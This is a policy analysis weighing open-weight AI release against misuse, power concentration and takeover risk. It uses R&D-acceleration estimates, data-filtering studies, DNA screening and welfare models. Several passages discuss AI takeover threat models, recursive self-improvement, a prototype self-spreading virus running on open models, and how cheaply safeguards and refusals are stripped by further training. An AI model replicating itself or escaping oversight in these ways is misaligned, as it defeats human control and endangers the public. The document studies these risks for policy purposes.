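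The best closed models have probably passed Greenblatt's 1.5-times level. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which implies that AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But the estimate of the overall pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. In that case, AI would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is below Greenblatt's level. His level also refers to algorithmic progress alone, which METR's measure doesn't isolate.

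This happened faster than Greenblatt expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that he had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

METR's figures describe a frontier laboratory using its own models, so they don't show that any open model has reached the same level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July 2026 were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If open models trail by four to eight months, they would match those models roughly between mid-November 2026 and mid-March 2027.

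Evaluators may not notice straight away. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Open models are closer to the replication level than the research comparison suggests. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that academic researchers built a prototype computer virus that runs on open-weight models and can sustain and spread itself. The prototype shows that someone who wants a self-spreading AI system no longer needs a closed model. But people designed the software around the models, so it falls short of a model deciding to replicate and doing so alone.

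Greenblatt's favourable view therefore still applies to most open models, but perhaps not to the next generation of the strongest ones. In 2025 he assumed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish models above these levels. Chinese developers' releases in 2026 make that assumption less reliable.

### Whether a closed lead protects against open models

The blogger Scott Alexander is less worried about takeover by open models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he argues that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably share human goals, so hobbyists with open models wouldn't be undoing a solution the big companies had found. If the companies did find one, their models would be about six months ahead of open models. Well-behaved closed models could use that time to warn people and prepare defences, and Alexander thinks they would keep their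 advantage after dangerous open models appeared.

Alexander is neutral about open weights and doubts that they can last. He expects governments to ban them after the first serious attacks, so he thinks campaigning against them early would waste political effort. But he doesn't apply this reasoning to takeover by a superintelligent AI, because such a system would avoid alarming anyone until it was ready.

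His argument about the lead depends on the closed models being safe, which the companies' plans make less likely. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most AI development to their own systems, which would necessarily reduce human oversight. If a closed model takes over, the lead won't protect anyone. Open models might then help by letting outsiders study similar, though older, systems.

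The lead might not stay at six months either. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that companies will have growing reasons to keep their best models for internal research. This would lengthen their lead over open models, but it would also prevent outside defenders from using the companies' best models to prepare.

A slowdown at the frontier would shorten closed models' lead over open ones, and a six-month pause by the leading companies could eliminate it if open developers continued. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* argues that open models may be much riskier during a slowdown. So people who rely on the lead for safety can't consistently support a pause that covers only closed developers.

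Faster progress has a more complicated effect. If closed laboratories advance twice as fast, they make as much progress in six months as they used to make in a year. Their models might be much better at building defences, but legislatures and hospitals would still have only six months to adopt them.

Alexander's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that an open model won't be the first to threaten a takeover, but it is less reassuring about what happens later, when many people have systems powerful enough to do so. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian parliamentarians that openly spreading ever more powerful models forever could create an unstable world that people can't control, according to openparliament.ca. He still favoured opening every model that doesn't carry such risks.

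### Whether computing power keeps open models in check

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, makes a related argument that owning the weights of a strong model doesn't let anyone build a stronger one. According to the essay, current open models aren't intelligent enough, and can't work for long enough, to begin improving themselves, and smaller laboratories lack the computing power for training and research. The essay concludes that governments should stop frontier development, and that this doesn't require banning open weights.

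The evidence on computing power mostly supports this. Locus needed huge amounts of computing power to beat the human baseline, even though it was only improving existing models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. Hedlin notes that the United States hosts an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, which also limits Chinese developers.

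But a government or large company could use published weights in its own data centres, and the release would help it most if its own models were worse than the published one. Limited computing power would also be less of a constraint if researchers found ways to improve models with much less of it.

Takeover might not require self-improvement. Large numbers of unsupervised copies could do damage at their existing level of ability, and the prototype virus suggests they could keep running on other people's computers. The shortage of computing power is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that open models will speed up AI research than to doubt that they will spread out of control.

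### A range for ΔA

No study supports a precise value for ΔA, so the figures below are judgements about one release. For a model below Greenblatt's capability levels, the assumed change in risk is at most one part in 1,000. For a model above those levels, it is a rise of one part in 100, because the model could speed up AI research or spread without supervision.

| Model and effect | ΔA if takeover has a 30% chance | ΔA if it has a 5% chance |
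|---|---|---|
| Below the levels, and mostly helps safety research | −0.03 points | −0.005 points |
| Below the levels, and the effects cancel | 0 | 0 |
| Below the levels, and mostly speeds up AI | +0.03 points | +0.005 points |
| Above the levels | +0.3 points | +0.05 points |

If an equally capable open model would appear within months anyway, all of these figures move towards zero. The exception is a release that reveals a new training method, because other developers can keep using the method after they have stopped using the model.

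## Safeguards and partial release that shift the break-even

The estimates so far assume that a developer publishes a model as it stands. A developer can also make the model less dangerous before release or give the weights to fewer people, and governments can make any model harder to misuse. Most of these measures lower ΔM, but some also lower B or ΔC.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

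Filtering the training data lowers the chance that a model is capable enough to help someone start an epidemic, which was the most uncertain factor in the biological estimate of ΔM. In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dual-use biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when they couldn't compare the possible answers, and their general knowledge wasn't measurably worse.

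To see whether the effect would last, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as models protected after training, but that is still a small amount. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of undoing the filter at under $100 for someone who already has suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the bigger obstacle, since the harmless substitute they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

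Filtering therefore hinders a novice working alone but does little to stop a skilled team. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a skilled team can also publish its altered version for everyone else. The effect on ΔM so depends on how much dangerous ability the filter removes and on the chance that nobody restores and republishes it. If the filter removes 80% of that ability and the chance is 50%, ΔM falls by 40%, which lowers the middle biological estimate from 0.06 points a year to about 0.04.

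The first of those figures may be far too high. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin over guessing by only a third. Using a third instead of 80% lowers ΔM by a sixth, to about 0.05. Both results also come from written tests, not laboratory work.

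Filtering might work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the effect grew with model size. But Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters, so this trend is only weak evidence about models that large.

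A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, although a person who has already found that information needs the model less. Filtering also looks less promising against hacking, because finding software flaws takes skills close to those of ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

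*Position* (2026) warns that the same filters also let a developer suppress any information it considers unwanted. A government that could dictate the filter could shape the information in every copy of a model. Downloading the weights would not protect users from this, so ΔC would be smaller.

### Training that resists later changes

Protections added to a finished model have a poor record. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that the inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers find that the best methods last for several hundred. Developers who rely on such a method shouldn't lower their estimate of ΔM much until someone else has tested the method.

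Starting safeguards earlier, during training, seems to help. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much further training to regain the lost knowledge as a model with filtering alone. But that was only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of its original training. The advantage was threefold in their smallest model, so it could be much larger in frontier models, but it is too early to count on that.

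Specialised biology models have the same weakness. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins, which made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international statement of research priorities, call data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to strip out after release, but these results suggest that this is mainly because the other safeguards are even weaker.

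### Modules that a developer can leave out

Filtering takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers, unless the developer pays to train a second, unfiltered model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper alternative at the research company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. They added a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and steered the training so that most of what the model learned about virology, for example, ended up in the virology module. A developer could delete that module from the published weights and keep the complete model for vetted users.

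Researchers built an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the knowledge nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore with further training. The method needed one training run where filtering would have needed five. It also outperformed filtering when half of the training data lacked subject labels, as much real data does.

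Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, those without the virology module fell further behind complete models as size increased. However, Roland and colleagues note that larger models without the module were still better at virology than smaller ones without it. An attacker needs a certain level of ability, however far that is below the best available, so a large enough model might be dangerous even without the module.

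Modules should lower ΔM about as much as filtering does, while reducing B less. They do less for ΔC, because the developer and the people it approves keep abilities that everyone else lacks. These conclusions are preliminary, because Anthropic hasn't used the method in its Claude models and the tests measured how well models predicted text, which may not match how well they do practical work.

### Screening DNA orders

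When companies that make DNA screen their customers and orders, they reduce the rise in epidemic risk that capable AI would cause, because someone who has learned how to make a virus still needs the materials. Unlike any safeguard inside a new model, screening works whichever model the attacker used, including one that was stolen or released years ago.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the government issued a national policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers who verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but regretted that it covers only researchers with federal money, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that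 it applies only within the United States. The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is not assured of enough funding to carry out the policy.

A lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the effect on ΔM depends on whether suppliers apply the same checks to all customers. Congress could require them to, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that legislative text already exists. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

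The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If an attacker chose a supplier at random, meeting both targets would stop about 72% of orders for dangerous sequences (80% of 90%). The share would be lower if attackers could tell which suppliers were lax, so the plan also calls for keeping them unsure.

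The middle estimate of ΔM already allows for some screening. If better screening halved that estimate, it would fall from 0.6 points to 0.3 over ten years without a substitute, while the middle estimate of ΔC would stay at 0.25. Leaving out the other terms, release would then be better at any loss ratio above 1.2, rather than above 2.4. Someone with a loss ratio of 2 would switch from opposing the release to favouring it without changing their mind about the model or how bad each catastrophe would be.

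Screening widens the range in which release is the better choice because it doesn't reduce B or ΔC. But NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* warns that AI tools for biology may help people evade screening, and describes an early attempt by Google DeepMind to watermark AI-designed proteins so that suppliers can recognise them. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would lower ΔM in another way, by making an epidemic less likely to kill a million people. None of this helps against cyberattacks, for which the nearest equivalent is getting patches to users faster.

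### How much partial release keeps

A developer can also release the weights later, or to fewer people. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asserts that staged and vetted access preserve many of the benefits of openness, but gives no figures. The shares below are judgements relative to publishing the weights immediately, and they assume that a substitute for the model is six months away.

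| Option | Share of B kept | Share of ΔC kept | Share of ΔM incurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish after two weeks | 92% | 92% | 92% or less |
| Publish after three months of staged access | 50% to 60% | 50% | 50% or less |
| Weights for vetted researchers only | 10% to 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Hosted access for outside auditors | Under 5% | Under 10% | Almost none |

Delaying a release reduces both its benefits and its harms, so delay alone helps only when the first weeks are unusually dangerous or defenders can use the time. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 would sacrifice about 8% of a six-month benefit. For a release close to the break-even point, the delay is worthwhile if it prevents more than 8% of the harm, which seems likely if security teams are patching flaws in the meantime.

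Staged access gives a developer a chance to stop before releasing the weights. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then planned wider access, and published the weights last. The early stages can reveal what the model can do, but vetted partners don't use it as criminals would, so an uneventful trial is weak evidence that it won't be misused.

Giving weights only to researchers is riskier than it looks, because a single leak turns it into a full release. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. Even if each of 200 recipients had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one did would be about 18% a year, and 86% over ten years. Restricted release therefore makes the most sense when a substitute will soon be available anyway.

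In that case, partial releases can be the best option. On the middle estimates, full release for six months adds 0.03 points of misuse risk and removes 0.0125 points of concentration risk. With the shares in the table, researcher-only release adds 0.0015 points and removes 0.0025. Counting only those two terms, researcher-only release does better than controlled access at any loss ratio above 0.6, and full release does better than researcher-only release only above about 2.9. Many people who reject full release should therefore still accept researcher-only release.

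Hosted access lets auditors test a model without holding a copy. It helps mainly by finding faults, which lowers the risk of takeover, and it adds almost no misuse risk. It does little for ΔC because the developer can end it at any time. Researcher access has a milder version of this problem because whoever approves the researchers can leave out critics.

### Two procedures for deciding

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. Before release, it would have the developer:

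1. estimate how dangerous the model would be with its safeguards removed;
2. try to bring out its worst abilities through hostile training, and give auditors full access to the weights;
3. compare the results with existing models and tools;
4. consider who could use the model, in what settings, and how well society could cope;
5. place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.

A model belongs in the green zone, where the developer may publish the weights, only if even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer should stage or restrict access, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. The developer should set stricter capability limits than it would for a closed model, and periodically check whether small risks from successive releases have added up. Because the fourth step takes society's defences into account, better DNA screening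 could move a model from yellow to green.

The framework's main weakness is its lack of numbers. Zones depend on a "holistic judgment", so two honest assessors could put the same model in different ones. The framework uses GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release but doesn't assign it a zone. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, which is hard to reconcile with a green zone, although Anthropic is a competitor. The framework also doesn't examine loss of control, on the grounds that there isn't substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This amounts to setting ΔA to zero, which will be harder to defend once open models can speed up AI research or spread by themselves.

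Özcan and colleagues would give public bodies more of the work. Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and risk thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and infrastructure. Developers would have to present credible evidence that the risks of a release can be managed. Most models could still be open. If a model is above the risk threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, under rules like those that protect the medical data in UK Biobank. Others could use it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't expose the weights.

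This puts the burden of proof on developers, whereas Brooks wants to place it on governments. Developers must show that release is safe, but nobody has to show that withholding the weights is safe. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never qualify, which would leave most of the world without access to them, and they think this may be the safest course. Someone who fears concentrated power would want to avoid that outcome. A fairer version of the scheme would weigh ΔC before assigning a tier.

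Both procedures also depend on other developers following them. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

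## A published welfare model comparing four release policies

A developer following either procedure still needs a way to compare its options. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* starts from a set of assumptions and ranks four release policies. It scores each policy by welfare, meaning the benefits to society minus the harms, with later years counting for less. Its examples come mostly from cybersecurity.

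### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people who might use such a model into three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can go looking for a substitute if the developer withholds the weights.
- Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get, so their number grows as access becomes cheaper.
- Dispersed defenders are the many independent companies and volunteers who maintain software. They know different programs and languages, so a larger group finds flaws that one expert team would miss.

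The developer chooses one of four policies. The table gives Commey's baseline assumptions about how many defenders each policy reaches and how much opportunistic misuse it allows, relative to a value of 1 for minimally restricted weights.

| Policy | Reach among defenders | Opportunistic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Early access for selected defenders, then safeguarded weights | 0.48, then 1 | 0.04, then 0.38 |
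| Safeguarded open weights at once | 1 | 0.38 |
| Minimally restricted open weights at once | 1 | 1 |

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove any safeguards, so the safeguards deter only opportunists. The safeguards also make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

### Who gains more from release

Each group has its own yearly rate, λ, of finding a substitute for a withheld model. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait about 13 months on average (λ = 0.95) and defenders about 17 months (λ = 0.70). Publishing the weights ends the wait for both. With a yearly discount rate, ρ, of 0.35, release adds 1/(λ + ρ) years of discounted access, which is 0.77 years for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Release always adds more access for the slower group, so withholding favours adversaries whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

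After one year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have found a substitute without the release, so release makes a difference to the other 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders. Opportunistic attackers rarely look for substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model.

More access for defenders doesn't guarantee more protection, because the model may be more useful for attacking than for defending. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to the adversaries. After a year, release has still added slightly more capability for adversaries (0.68) than for defenders (0.61).

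The argument also depends on adversaries having routes to a substitute that defenders lack, such as theft. If the usual substitute is another company's open-weight model, both groups can download it on the same day and most of the difference disappears. Commey's formulas treat the two waits as independent, which, as Commey acknowledges, rules out shared events. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a shared event such as an open-weight release may be the most likely way for either group to get a substitute.

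### The threshold for release

Commey uses a simplified version of the welfare model to find how fast adversaries must be for release to beat controlled access. In an example with invented figures, sophisticated adversaries would do 10 units of harm a year with the AI model. Release also adds 3 units of harm from opportunists and a permanent loss equivalent to 1 unit a year, but it lets defenders prevent 5 units of harm and brings 2 units of other benefits.

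If adversaries could never find a substitute, release would cost 10 + 3 + 1 − 5 − 2 = 7 units a year. But they will find one eventually, and the harm they do after that would happen under either policy. In discounted terms, the unavoidable share of their harm is λ/(λ + ρ). Release is better when this share is larger than θ, which is the net cost of release divided by the adversaries' harm, here 7/10 or 0.7. Solving for λ gives the threshold rate

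> λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

With ρ at 0.35, λ* is 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 0.82 per year. Release is therefore better if adversaries would take less than about 1.2 years on average to find a substitute. The table varies only the harm from opportunists.

| Added harm from opportunists | θ | λ* | Release is better if adversaries' average wait is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.9 years |
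| 3 units | 0.7 | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| 5 units | 0.9 | 3.15 | 4 months |
| 6 units or more | 1 or more | None | Control is always better |

In the last row, control is better even if a hostile state already has an equally good model, because withholding the weights still keeps them from opportunists. There is also no threshold if θ is zero or less, because the benefits of release then outweigh its harms however slow the adversaries are.

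### What early access has to achieve

Under the early-access policy, defenders get a head start only if they finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts w years, the chance that they finish first is

> μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)w))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the window never closed, and the bracketed term lowers that chance to account for the window closing. The table compares Commey's baseline with one of the paper's harder cases, in which defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months.

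| Length of window | Baseline (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast adversaries (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 11% |

In the harder case, extending the window achieves almost nothing, so the developer would do better to help defenders work faster. Commey recommends tying early access to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems.

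Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, provides some real-world evidence. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic announced about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American firms in the programme with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The American firms' disclosures of software flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The rise was only about 40% relative to other large firms outside China, so part of the 120% may reflect other differences between American and Chinese firms.

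The share of the American firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds. But because the firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws, the share would have fallen by about half even if attackers had exploited as many as before. The result is therefore better evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers than that early access stopped attacks. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the patches, and Commey's formula counts a system as protected only once the patch is installed.

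Volunteers who maintain open-source software have been much slower than the large firms. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws by 22 May, though Anthropic had disclosed many of the flaws to them only recently. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Five months into the programme, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, most of which had not yet reached Anthropic's public ledger. A single value of μ cannot represent both companies with large security teams and volunteers with backlogs.

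Early access can also help people outside the programme. Mosk found that independent researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' software began reporting about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' products. A developer can reach many defenders without publishing weights. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes how OpenAI expanded an identity-checked service to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

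*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model and finds stronger support for early access. Defenders must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, then wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit. If both sides get each new AI model at the same time, attacks become more frequent as models improve, and defenders end up hardly better off. Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the model, and the best length for Mythos Preview was about 24 weeks.

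However, Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay one model generation behind until the developer lets them catch up. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than 24 weeks after the Mythos announcement, and the model was nearly as good as Mythos at building exploits. Commey's main addition is that adversaries can find a substitute before the window closes. The skill levels in *The Oracle's Gambit* also come from five simulated experts, all run on the same OpenAI model, so 24 weeks is only a rough figure.

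### The ranking and how stable it is

For the full comparison, Commey replaces the simplified model with one in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. Commey also computes the best length for the early-access window, up to two years, then repeats the comparison at 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly across a range for each input. The units of welfare have no meaning outside the model, and higher (less negative) values are better.

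| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of points where it is best | The same, with the widest ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for 1.72 years, then safeguarded weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Safeguarded weights are the best policy at 43.6% of the points within the ranges. That share would be the probability that they are best only if every point within the ranges were equally likely and every point outside them were impossible. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the arguments, and different ranges give different shares. Controlled access, for example, is best at 7.7% of points with the narrowest ranges and 32.3% with the widest.

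The scan is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access is the best policy at 25.3% of points in the quarter of the range where adversaries find substitutes most slowly, and at 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest. For opportunistic misuse, the share rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range to 38.2% in the highest. The number of casual attackers a release would create therefore matters much more in the scan than the speed of sophisticated adversaries, which is the paper's main subject.

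Changing just one input can also reorder the baseline ranking. Commey doesn't report the thresholds below, but they follow from the published formulas if every other input stays at its baseline.

| Input | Baseline | Value that changes the winner | New best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders' average wait under controlled access | 17 months | Under about 4 months | Controlled access |
| Share of opportunistic misuse that safeguards deter | 62% | Under about 18% | Controlled access |
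| One-time loss from safeguarded release | 0.38 | Above about 1.17 | Controlled access |
| One-time loss from controlled access | 0 | Above about 0.11 | Safeguarded weights at once |
| Discount rate | 0.35 | 0.05 | Safeguarded weights at once |

The defenders' wait is the most questionable of these inputs. Commey's controlled access resembles a closed programme like Glasswing, in which most defenders have to find a substitute. If a developer sells access to anyone, defenders can use the model from the first day, and controlled access is then the best policy on the baseline figures. Even the widest range in the scan stops at an average wait of eight months. Assuming a long wait is still reasonable if the developer's filters block the security work defenders need to do.

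Safeguards may deter less opportunistic misuse than the welfare model's 62%, because opportunists can download a copy of the AI model after someone else has removed its refusals. If safeguards deter less than about 42%, immediate safeguarded release does worse than controlled access.

A discount rate of 0.35 makes harm a year from now count about 30% less than harm today, which is very steep for a decision about lives. A lower rate favours release, because withholding the weights only delays adversaries, while release reaches more defenders and that gain lasts. Commey keeps the rate fixed throughout the scan.

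### What the model leaves to its user

Users have to supply the expected loss from a catastrophe, as the one-time loss from release, because the model doesn't estimate how bad a catastrophe would be or how likely a release is to cause one. In the baseline, that loss is 0.38, less than a quarter of the ongoing harm from attacks under the same policy (1.70). Someone who thinks a release could contribute to an epidemic that kills a million people might enter a much larger figure, and controlled access would then rank first.

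Power concentration enters the model only through broad terms. Commey counts competition and local control among the yearly benefits of release, and political capture of the provider among the one-time losses from controlled access. The baseline sets that loss to zero, which assumes that closed control never leads to lasting unchecked rule. Someone with a high loss ratio should reject that assumption, and a loss of 0.11 is enough to make immediate release rank first. AI takeover has no term of its own, so a user would have to add ΔA to the one-time loss from release, or subtract it if release makes takeover less likely.

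Commey describes the inputs as illustrative and lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

1. how long sophisticated adversaries need to find an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long different defenders need to find one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long defenders take to turn access into tested protection that is in use;
4. how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
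5. how much extra protection a wider group of defenders produces, and whether a given capability is cheaper to use for attack or for defence;
6. how often providers' filters block legitimate defensive work, as happened to Hugging Face, how quickly a defender can get an exception, and whether sensitive data can stay on the defender's own computers.

Mosk's study has since supplied part of the third, for large companies. The fourth would be the most valuable to measure because opportunistic misuse affects the scan so strongly.

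### Other formal models of openness

Commey's model is about which policy society should prefer, whereas most other formal models are about what developers will choose. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model a research race in which each laboratory cares about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival. Publishing a model brings a laboratory help from outside contributors, but rivals also learn from it. If the same rival remains the best, the laboratory should publish when it gains more than that rival does. For example, a laboratory that would gain 3 units of progress should publish if its best rival would gain 1, but not if the rival would gain 5.

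Laboratories that are far behind usually have more reason to publish, because the leaders learn little from them. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) similarly finds that a company with a larger quality lead over open models has more reason to stay closed. This fits a market in which Chinese companies publish their best models while the leading American companies keep theirs private. It also helps explain where substitutes come from, which Commey takes as given. But Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress and leave out misuse, so in their model a discovery that helps someone make a weapon counts as a gain.

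Two papers use economic models to study regulation. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds that forcing a developer to be fully open can reduce total welfare, because the developer changes its licence fee in response and the early losses can exceed the later gains. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) studies laws that exempt "open-source" models from some rules, as the EU's AI Act does. It finds that an AI model's initial performance determines whether a stricter definition of open source or a larger penalty has more effect on the developer's decision to release it.

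## Where the verdict flips: probability ranges and capability levels

Commey's model requires users to supply the losses from catastrophe, power concentration and takeover. The earlier estimates of ΔM, ΔC, ΔA and B can fill that gap if combined in the break-even formula. The calculation below is original to this report, and several of its inputs are judgements.

### The inputs in one place

Every figure covers ten years and compares publishing a model's weights with controlled access. The model is clearly better than any open one, and no equally capable open model appears in that time, except in the examples with a substitute. The effects build up steadily, and later years count as much as earlier ones.

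A misuse catastrophe is one that kills at least a million people. On Righetti's range for the size of an epidemic, such catastrophes would kill nearly 5 million people on average, a loss of about $50 trillion at $10 million per life. Some earlier examples used $10 trillion, the cost of exactly a million deaths. Using that figure here would make ordinary benefits look five times as important as they should. Counting only deaths, a takeover that killed two-thirds of humanity would be about 1,000 times as bad as the average misuse catastrophe.

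| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk added (ΔM) | 0.025 points | 0.6 points | 6 points |
| Concentration risk removed (ΔC) | 0.005 points | 0.25 points | 3.4 points |
| Ordinary benefits per year (B), net of extra cybercrime | −$34 billion | $6 billion | $20 billion |
| The same over ten years, as misuse risk | −0.68 points | 0.12 points | 0.4 points |
| Change in takeover risk (ΔA) | −0.005 points | 0 | +0.005 points |
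| Loss ratio | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The low figure for B is $2 billion of savings minus $36 billion of extra crime, which is probably too pessimistic. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $24 billion higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. That difference reflects all AI rather than one release, although only part of the world's losses are reported to the FBI. The range for ΔA is the earlier estimate for someone who gives takeover a 5% chance. For someone who gives it a 30% chance, the range is six times as wide.

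ΔM covers only biology. The earlier rough estimate was that catastrophic cyberattacks would add about 0.02 points, or 0.24 at the high end. The true figure could be negative if defenders gain more than attackers.

With the middle values, release breaks even at a loss ratio of (0.6 − 0.12) / 0.25, or about 1.9. Someone who thinks lasting concentration is three times as bad as a catastrophe with 5 million deaths should favour release, but someone who thinks the two are equally bad should oppose it.

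### The grid

The grid leaves out B and ΔA. Each cell gives the loss ratio above which release is better, which is ΔM divided by ΔC.

| ΔM | ΔC 0.005 | ΔC 0.05 | ΔC 0.25 | ΔC 0.5 | ΔC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 points | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 points | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
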